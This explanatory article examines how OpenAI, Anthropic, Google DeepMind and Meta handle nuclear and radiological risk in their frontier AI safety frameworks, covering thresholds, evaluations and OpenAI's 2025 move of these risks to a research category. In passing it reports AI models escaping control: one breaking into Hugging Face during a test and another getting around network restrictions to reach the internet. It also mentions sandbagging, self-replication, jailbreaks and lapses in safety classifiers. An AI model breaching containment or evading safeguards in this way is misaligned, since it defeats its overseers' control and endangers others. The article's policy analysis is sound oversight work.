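# Nuclear and radiological risk in frontier AI safety frameworks

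## What are nuclear and radiological risks, and how do AI safety frameworks handle them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has one. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a small part of these frameworks, and their place in them is unsettled. Nuclear risk is the risk that a model helps someone obtain or build a weapon that releases energy by nuclear fission or fusion. Radiological risk is the risk that a model helps someone spread radioactive material, or expose people to it, without a nuclear explosion.

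OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, included nuclear and radiological risks among the dangers it tracked most closely from December 2023 until April 2025, when it moved them to a list of subjects for further research. At that time, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, covered them under a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI in nuclear command and control is a separate issue, in which software could influence how a state uses weapons it already has.

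### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits heavy atoms. In the more powerful types, light atoms then fuse. One weapon can destroy a city. Estimates of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000, and both bombs were small by later standards.

Building a nuclear weapon is hard mainly for physical reasons. The builder needs fissile material, the forms of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and very few countries have the industry to produce it. Turning the material into a working device is also a large engineering task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document of May 2026, lists fissile material and specialised equipment among the barriers and describes the necessary expertise as extensive and classified.

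Radiological weapons spread radiation without a chain reaction. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, which Euronews (2019) described as a conventional explosive combined with radioactive material to spread radiation over a wider area. The materials are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon, because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has criticized the country's security for these sources for years. In 2022 it wrote that weaknesses in federal licensing made such materials too easy for bad actors to obtain.

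The harm also differs in kind, as a 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia showed. People opened an abandoned radiotherapy source without knowing what it was, and its contents passed through many hands. Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns, according to *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Clean-up crews demolished seven homes and various other buildings, stripped the topsoil from large areas and produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. In a sign of the alarm, a monitoring station in a stadium screened more than 112,000 people over two months, according to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin. The accident was unintentional, so it sets no upper limit on the harm from an attack, but it shows that disruption can extend far beyond the deaths.

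Estimates for a deliberate attack follow the same pattern. GAO's 2019 report *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* cited two studies from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. The studies estimated that a large dirty bomb would cause about $30 billion in damage and 1,500 deaths, and a considerably smaller one $24 billion and 800 deaths. All of the estimated deaths result from the evacuation, as frightened people hurry to leave the city.

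The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian radioactive material in the United States, was more skeptical. Its published response said that GAO had "assumed" the $30 billion figure, and cited a government task force that had found no significant gaps in the protection of radioactive sources. The figure does come from one laboratory's modelling, and later reports that repeat it add little evidence. The American Nuclear Society's *Federal watchdog says NRC needs to address more radiological risks* repeated the figure of up to $30 billion when GAO returned to the subject in 2024, but a passage of the new audit quoted by Gizmodo cites Sandia's work from 2017 and 2018 as the source.

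Other research supports the general picture, though not the exact sum. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, showed 625 people a mock newspaper article and newscasts about a dirty bomb in the Los Angeles financial district, then asked how ready they would be to return to normal life there. The researchers concluded that changes in public behaviour would cost 15 times as much as the immediate damage. That multiple is rough, because people's answers to a mock newscast are a weak guide to what they would do after a real attack. *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks* (Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt, 2007) also examines how attackers could use dirty bombs to shut down the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, with the aim of causing economic and psychological damage.

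### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from a threat model, which describes who could do serious harm with an AI model's help and how. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and then tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer must put the safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

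OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the sequence most clearly for biological and chemical weapons. The threat model is a terrorist attack with a known agent by people outside any government. A model crosses the High threshold if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating such an agent. OpenAI tests for this with automated evaluations, which it can repeat often, and slower studies by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI cannot release a High model to the public until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A further threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent or could carry out the whole production cycle without people. At that point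 OpenAI commits to halting development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that a model called Astra was the company's first to meet its top threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity, and that the model needed stronger safeguards as a result.

Testing is usually the weakest step in this process. Developers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluations instead measure answers to expert questions or performance on related tasks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. The company also uses expert testing and outside evaluations, and it says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out.

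The tests try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. A chatbot that explains nuclear fission as well as a school textbook provides no uplift. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) compared models with textbooks and search engines, while the 2025 version compares them with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as AI improves, so a novice who could get the same help from a competitor's chatbot in 2025 still counts as having gained something.

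The risk also depends on who receives the help. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model as medium risk if it helped existing experts create a known CBRN threat, and as high risk if it helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field do so. A beginner who becomes able to do the whole task is a new potential attacker, while an expert who saves a month was already dangerous.

Building a weapon takes more than knowledge, however, and uplift in knowledge does not directly provide the rest. The physical differences between the weapons therefore matter for AI policy. Even with perfect instructions, a group cannot build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. In its 2023 text, OpenAI said that wider access to CBRN threats would demand drastic action, "especially for biological and chemical risks", whose material requirements it called less onerous. Material for a radiological device is easier to obtain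 than fissile material, but the device is also simpler, so a model may provide less useful knowledge. Whether today's models provide real uplift towards either kind of weapon is disputed.

Developers also set a minimum level of harm for their frameworks to address, and radiological weapons are close to it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A nuclear explosion in a city is far above that minimum, while Sandia's large dirty bomb, at $30 billion and 1,500 deaths, falls somewhat short. But OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, and it covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The same dirty bomb is well above that minimum. Developers therefore disagree about radiological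 risk partly because they disagree about how large a disaster has to be before a framework should address it.

### Where the CBRN group came from

The CBRN grouping is much older than AI safety. Cold War armies trained their soldiers for atomic, biological and chemical attack under the initials ABC, and later NBC. Planners added the R, for radiological, as they came to worry about terrorists and radioactive material, and the term spread to police, fire and health services. The grouping suits these services because all four threats call for much the same work. Responders must detect a hazard that people may not be able to see, protect themselves, decontaminate victims and keep everyone else away, as they had to after the Goiânia accident.

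Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have far less in common for someone trying to make them than for emergency responders. They rely on different sciences and materials, and their costs differ enormously. AI developers nevertheless adopted the responders' list to sort the risks of making weapons.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together in its definition of the models that most concerned the government. On 18 December, OpenAI made CBRN one of its four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy, with a scale from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model to the public only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

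OpenAI wrote that it grouped certain risks partly for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list fairly compact. The resulting scale focused mainly on biology. Its example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, and its example of a catastrophic new threat was a biological agent of the most dangerous official class. The category included nuclear weapons by name, but the scale gave no example of dangerous nuclear help.

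### Merged, separate, demoted, omitted

Developers have since handled the nuclear and radiological part of CBRN in four ways. These risks are *merged* if one CBRN threshold covers them together with chemical and biological ones, *separate* if they have their own entry, *demoted* if the developer names them without attaching a binding threshold, and *omitted* if the developer does not name them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 omitted them; it covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, also omitted them. It had a biosecurity threshold but no nuclear one, and the company widened it to CBRN the following year.

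The labels "separate" and "demoted" can both apply to one framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a distinct "Nuclear and Radiological" entry but lists it under Research Categories, OpenAI's term for capabilities still under study without binding thresholds. OpenAI based the demotion on five criteria that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely.

| Date | Developer and document | Treatment |
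|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | Merged |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Omitted |
| February 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Omitted |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, second version | Merged |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | Merged |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Separate and demoted |
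| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Merged in name, demoted in effect |

The last entry, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has one CBRN heading with three tiers of risk, but the two upper tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI promises to continue researching threat models and consulting national security officials. A framework with a single CBRN heading can therefore look merged without having a nuclear threshold. The labels describe developers' written policies and are a poor measure of how well a model would resist a nuclear request. A company could have a merged threshold and hardly test the nuclear part, or demote nuclear risk and still block dangerous questions about it.

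Several of these documents have also changed since. According to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Its published notes on the 2026 versions do not mention nuclear weapons, so the 2025 entry in the table may not reflect its current position.

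OpenAI may be the next company to change its framework. When it issued the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thinks the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The reasons she gives concern cyberattacks and the monitoring of models, not nuclear risk.

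## Why did OpenAI move nuclear and radiological risk to a research category?

OpenAI moved these risks because they did not fit its new rule for choosing which dangers to track closely. It reported no new evidence that the danger had decreased.

### One category, four levels

In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated all CBRN threats on one four-level scale. A model reached the top level, Critical, if it let anyone create a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole production process itself when connected to the right equipment.

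OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. The score before safeguards had to reflect the worst case, so the company promised to test versions of the model given extra training for the particular misuse. If that score was High, OpenAI would tighten its security to prevent theft of the model. It would keep developing a model only if the score after safeguards was High or lower. It also promised to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

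These rules treated nuclear weapons the same way as biological ones. A model that enabled people with basic training to create a nuclear threat would have been rated High, regardless of its biological capabilities. But none of the sample tests in the beta contained a nuclear task. In one, people with doctorates in biology would write instructions for developing a biological agent, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and a chatbot, and OpenAI would compare their success. OpenAI added only one sentence saying the same would hold for nuclear and radiological professionals.

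OpenAI chose its 2023 categories by asking what could go catastrophically wrong, a test that nuclear weapons easily meet. It called the categories the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision, and it admitted that the levels were speculative.

### The 2025 criteria

Version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025, has a stricter rule. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with binding thresholds, only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said these criteria drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which omitted nuclear weapons. A capability that does not meet all the criteria can still become a Research Category if it could contribute to severe harm.

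Four of the five Research Categories concern what a model might do itself: act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform in tests, copy itself and acquire resources, or undermine its safeguards. "Nuclear and Radiological" is the only one about people using a model to make weapons.

OpenAI defines the radiological capability as being able to "meaningfully counterfactually enable" someone to create a threat, so only uplift counts. For nuclear weapons, a model qualifies if it can help someone make or obtain one, or significantly speed up that work, "while remaining undetected". The nuclear bar is lower because speeding up a programme counts even if it would have succeeded without AI. Obtaining a weapon presumably includes getting hold of one that already exists. The condition about detection suggests that OpenAI had secret programmes in mind, since governments watch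 for signs of nuclear work. The definition does not specify an attacker, whereas the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to novices.

OpenAI wrote that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context" because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment. Basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, it said, but the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. There are also physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. About radiological weapons, OpenAI wrote only that its nuclear work informs its efforts on them, and that it would put nuclear research first because nuclear risks are probably much more severe.

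Physical barriers are a reason to think that the risk is low, so someone who accepts that argument can be fairly relaxed about the move. Secrecy is a reason to think that an AI company cannot tell how high the risk is, which is not reassuring on its own. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave to each reason.

Neither obstacle was new in 2025. Nuclear weapons information was as secret in December 2023, when OpenAI tracked the risk, as it was sixteen months later. The main difference was that OpenAI now wanted a measurable threshold for every risk it tracked. It was also releasing models more often. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that its evaluations had to "scale" to keep up, and described a growing suite of automated tests. Nuclear tests are hard to automate if only people with access to secrets can grade the difficult answers. OpenAI did not link the pace of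 its releases to the nuclear decision. That link is an inference, but it fits the timing better than any change in the threat.

### Which criteria do the two risks fail?

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria nuclear and radiological capabilities fail, though it was more specific about other changes. It dropped persuasion from the framework because persuasion risks do not meet its definition of severe harm, and it said threat models for autonomous AI were not mature enough.

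The best clue is OpenAI's general description of Research Categories as capabilities that either need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, or cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Help with nuclear weapons would cause direct harm, so only the first description fits. OpenAI's summary of the update also describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations".

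The table applies all five criteria to each risk. The verdicts are inferences from OpenAI's definitions and from the facts about the weapons. OpenAI has published no such assessment.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes for a state, doubtful for a small group | Doubtful |
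| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Passes | Doubtful |
| Net new | An outcome that the same attacker could not reach, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Probably fails, less clearly | Probably fails |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly undo | Passes | Probably passes |

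A useful test of weapons knowledge needs questions that distinguish people who could build the weapon from people who could not, and graders who know the right answers. For biological weapons, OpenAI has experts who write questions about each stage of the process, and it can check the results against laboratory studies. The most important knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company outside the classified system can test whether a model understands the public physics but cannot easily tell whether its answers to harder questions are right.

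OpenAI found ways to test part of the risk. Before releasing o1, it had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects question a version it had not trained to refuse. When it explained the move to a research category, it said only that outsiders cannot "fully" study the subject. So the risk fails the "measurable" criterion only if a test must capture most of the risk.

OpenAI was also less strict about chemical weapons. These remain in a Tracked Category with biological weapons, but the company said it would prioritise biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category, so it accepted an indirect measure of chemical risk. A reasonable defence, which OpenAI did not offer, is that biological and chemical work share many laboratory skills, so a model that is good at one is probably useful for the other, while nuclear weapons work has no similar stand-in.

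Whether nuclear risk meets the "net new" criterion depends on the attacker. A nuclear weapon in the hands of a small group would be a new outcome, but the group would still lack fissile material, so it is doubtful that an AI model would make the difference. A government with its own fissile material and engineers could use a model's help, but governments built nuclear weapons long before AI, so the risk in that case looks less new.

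That is why nuclear risk probably fails the "net new" criterion, but there are two counterarguments. First, the criterion covers cost as well as outcome, so a secret programme that became much cheaper or much easier to hide might count as new. Second, no public tool in 2021 could supply classified expertise, so a model that worked it out independently would provide something new almost by definition. Whether nuclear risk is "net new" therefore depends partly on what models can do, which OpenAI said it could not fully study.

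OpenAI's argument from secrecy does not apply to radiological risk, because OpenAI made it only about nuclear weapons. Radiological risk more likely falls short of the severity bar, since Sandia's estimate for a large dirty bomb is below it. A worse attack is conceivable, so the table entry is "doubtful" rather than "fails". The 2023 beta defined catastrophe more loosely, including the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and a dirty bomb could have met that definition.

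Radiological weapons probably also fail the "net new" criterion, because a group with radioactive material would need little help from a model to build a crude device. They probably pass the last criterion because, although crews can clean contaminated land, as they did in Goiânia, the panic and evacuation are immediate.

OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risk as one entry, but it could come to treat them differently. If it gained access to good classified tests, it might be able to measure nuclear capabilities and would have less reason to leave them untracked. Better tests would not change how much harm a dirty bomb can do, so under OpenAI's own definitions, radiological risk might stay a research category even if the company could measure it perfectly, unless it lowered the severity threshold.

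### What the move changed

OpenAI must test every new frontier model it plans to release, and major updates, in each Tracked Category. If a model crosses a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to apply safeguards or security controls, or to halt development.

None of this applies to a Research Category. OpenAI instead promises to develop the threat models, improve measurement methods and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It reviews each category periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the evidence justifies a change in practice.

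If a test showed that a model could help someone with basic training create a nuclear threat, the model would have been rated High under the 2023 rules. OpenAI would have had to secure it against theft and keep it from the public until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. The 2025 rules set no risk level for this category. They list only a "potential response", which is to heighten safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government, taking account of the difficulty of handling classified information. OpenAI could still delay the release, but the framework would not require it to.

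Nuclear risk also lost some smaller protections that Tracked Categories have. OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations for Tracked Categories, and says it will seek outside evaluations of tracked capabilities when it thinks a release warrants them. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in the relevant Tracked Category, but it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

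Cybersecurity is still a Tracked Category, and a recent case shows how a threshold can affect a model's development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Even so, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. Constantin reported that the new monitoring system adds about 20% to computing costs.

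OpenAI took these steps on a preliminary and uncertain result because it had already defined "Critical" in writing and could see that Astra was close to it. An equally uncertain nuclear result would be harder to act on, because there is no written threshold for nuclear risk and staff would first have to agree that the result mattered.

OpenAI can also halt work for reasons other than a capability threshold. In September 2026 a model in training got around the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded to this containment failure by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI could do the same over a nuclear result, but that decision would be a matter of judgement.

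The 2023 rules were also weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's leadership could overrule the Safety Advisory Group under both versions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had promised independent audits and tests of models given extra training for misuse in the 2023 beta, and had ignored both promises. If he is right, the binding nuclear threshold that OpenAI removed in 2025 was never very reliable.

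### What stayed

OpenAI said it would keep building safeguards that stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about building weapons, and keep testing how well the models refuse. The move therefore probably changed nothing that ordinary users would notice, and ChatGPT should have refused to help with a nuclear weapon in May 2025 just as it did in March.

Refusal tests do not replace capability tests, though, because they measure only how often a model declines a dangerous request. Capability tests measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, so OpenAI runs them on versions that rarely refuse. Stein-Perlman noted in the same post that safeguards usually work when someone just asks a harmful question, but that users can get around them with tricks known as jailbreaks. For High biological risks, OpenAI has to set a standard for how well its safeguards must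 work and report the evidence to the Safety Advisory Group. It has no such obligation for nuclear questions, so a model could have a good refusal rate and still have a dangerous capability that nobody had measured.

OpenAI also retained its promise to work with the US government, which may matter more than the rest. If secrecy is the obstacle, only people with access to secret information can remove it. But OpenAI said only that it would "engage with US national security stakeholders" on how to assess the risks, without naming an agency or setting a date.

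### How people reacted

Most of the public reaction in April 2025 concerned other parts of the update. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad it had updated the framework. The loss of the persuasion category also drew criticism. Nuclear specialists appear to have said little in public about the change, so OpenAI's claim about classified research seems to have had little public scrutiny from the people best able to judge it.

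Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, criticised much of the update in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but accepted the demotion of nuclear and radiological risk. "I can live with that," he wrote. He considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats, and thought that nuclear and radiological risks were still getting their proper share of attention. He was less satisfied with OpenAI's reasoning. He would mostly have been happy for it to say that these threats are not the main problem, but he thought it had instead relied on the difficulty of testing them without classified information. He was surprised that nobody had solved that problem yet.

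His reading is mostly right. OpenAI did mention physical barriers, which are a reason to give the risk lower priority, but it concluded that nobody can fully study the subject in the open. If it believes the risk is low, it has not said so plainly.

Mowshowitz also objected to Research Categories in general, and his objection applies to nuclear risk more strongly than he suggested. He argued that a risk does not go away because it needs more research. He thought OpenAI should therefore define High and Critical levels for every Research Category, even where it cannot measure them, and judge models qualitatively in the meantime. If OpenAI suspected that a model was High, it should treat the model as High.

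OpenAI could reply that a threshold it cannot measure is worse than none, because it gives the public false confidence. It could also point out that it can never rule out nuclear capabilities it cannot test for. On a strict reading of Mowshowitz's rule, every advanced model might then count as High indefinitely, even though the difficulty of obtaining fissile material already limits the danger.

The reply has weaknesses. OpenAI had a rough nuclear threshold without good tests for sixteen months under the beta, and never reported that it caused any difficulty. Its precaution with Astra was also based on what it could not rule out. Expert judgement need not give the same answer for every model, since specialists can find one model's answers shallow and another's worrying, and they did not need a complete classified test to question o1. A threshold might also add little work. OpenAI says that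 it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so a model with strong protections against biological misuse would need fewer new ones for nuclear misuse. This overlap also limits the benefit of a threshold, because some of the protections would exist without it.

Stein-Perlman had no opinion on the removal of nuclear and radiological risks from the CBRN category, though he thought the new Research Categories "seem good". OpenAI's promise to publish evaluations mentions only Tracked Categories, and he found it unclear whether or when the company would measure the others. For nuclear risk, the loss of this commitment to publish may be the most serious effect of the change. A company can do excellent research with the government and have good reasons to keep the details secret, but if it does not have to report even that it ran a test, outsiders cannot tell whether it is testing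 carefully or not at all.

### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 treatment of nuclear risk still stands. In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and said it expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity on 1 September, apparently while OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

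In *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring, adding safeguards earlier in development, and using more computing power to understand how its systems reason and act. The published plans for the rewrite do not concern weapons. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not only a response to the Hugging Face breach.

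On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice, but did not say whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework.

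Safety cases could matter for nuclear risk because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the 2025 criteria, difficulty in measuring a danger is a reason not to track it, whereas in a safety case it would be a gap in the argument that the developer would have to fill or admit. But OpenAI's first guidelines are about training models safely and investigating cases where they misbehave, and it has not proposed a safety case for weapons misuse.

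OpenAI's most detailed account since then is *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It describes how the company protects models during research, internal use and public release, with a safety review required before a model moves to the next stage. The document deals mainly with models that might escape or misbehave, and it calls for training without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools. It does not replace the list of Tracked and Research Categories, and IT之家's summary of it mentions no nuclear measures.

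OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. Altman and Brockman would base the levels largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores would also be of little use for judging nuclear risk, because perplexity measures general ability and a model can improve greatly without learning anything useful to a weapon-maker. OpenAI wants to combine the measure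 with other evaluations, but has not said whether any of them would cover nuclear or radiological help.

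## Did Anthropic keep nuclear risk inside its thresholds?

Anthropic kept nuclear risk inside its thresholds until February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required safeguards for models that could give serious help with a nuclear or radiological weapon. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not explain the change in either the policy or the announcement. It covers all four kinds of weapon in a separate document that it wrote to comply with a Californian law.

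The practical loss is probably smaller than the new wording suggests, because Anthropic had been making its CBRN decisions mainly on biological evidence.

### The thresholds of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards. It had one CBRN threshold. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a second, for state weapons programmes. Version 2.2, in May, changed only a security rule about company insiders.

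Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the two thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift" the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. Anthropic's examples are designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

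Both thresholds cover nuclear weapons on a plain reading. CBRN-4 is closer to a realistic nuclear case, because it concerns states.

The full definitions, given in an appendix, fit biological weapons much better than nuclear or radiological ones. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had money and up to a year, but started with no specialist knowledge. No country has built its first nuclear weapon in a year, so a model's advice could hardly enable a beginner to do so. A year is plenty of time to build a crude dirty bomb, but a model would help little with that.

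The appendix also has looser wording than the main text. In the main text, a model must help someone both create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while in the appendix it is enough to help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying it. This could matter for radiological weapons, where getting the material is much of the work.

Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but it considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with organisations such as government AI safety institutes. The list may have included nuclear capabilities, but the public had no way to check.

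Anthropic defined CBRN-4 even more narrowly. The threshold "currently" meant raising a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. A model that transformed a country's nuclear programme would fit the general wording of CBRN-4 but not this working definition. The general wording therefore covered state nuclear programmes, but Anthropic had published no way to tell whether a model had reached the threshold for them.

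### What a model had to have once it crossed

A model that reached CBRN-3 needed the safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. To limit misuse by customers, the ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to build several layers of defence, test them by red-teaming (trying to make the model produce harmful output), and fix any jailbreak quickly. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but not by a state that specifically targeted the company.

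Anthropic left such states out because it expected further tests to show that the model would not meaningfully help them. If a model reached CBRN-4, the company expected to need a higher level, ASL-4, which it promised to describe later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it never clearly did so. For nuclear risk this was the more important gap, since states are the attackers most able to use a model's help.

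Anthropic's rules required it to show that a model was safely below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic also had to argue that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. Read literally, these rules made the difficulty of studying nuclear weapons outside a classified setting a reason to strengthen safeguards, whereas OpenAI treated that difficulty as a reason to stop tracking the weapons.

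Anthropic could have demoted nuclear risk in 2025 by moving it to a list of capabilities that needed more investigation before the company could set thresholds. That list, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, was much like OpenAI's Research Categories and contained only cyberattacks.

Under an exception to these commitments, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk in that case and to press the US government to act.

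### The evidence was biological

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

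That account includes no nuclear evidence. Anthropic also described the deployment standard as "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons from attackers with modest resources. Version 2.2 already allowed for this focus, since it required defences against misuse of "the capability in question". If biological tests triggered ASL-3, the defences had to work against biological misuse, and the standard did not extend them to nuclear questions. The security standard, by contrast, protected the whole model from theft, including any nuclear knowledge it had.

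Even the biological defences had gaps. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful conversations, to prevent its models from helping to build a biological weapon. In August 2026 the company disclosed that these classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the number of conversations at 133 million. A binding threshold requires a company to act, but outsiders depend on the company to find and report its own lapses.

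Anthropic's *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same imbalance. A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The card's CBRN section has one subsection on chemical risks and another on radiological and nuclear risks, and both fit on a single page with the start of the biological section. The biological test results fill ten subsections over about ten pages.

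Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, citing only biological evidence. In a trial with experts, the model helped people considerably more than earlier models had, and they made fewer critical errors, but the remaining errors still produced protocols that would not have worked. Anthropic wrote that this ruling was less clear than it would have liked and a clear one might soon be impossible.

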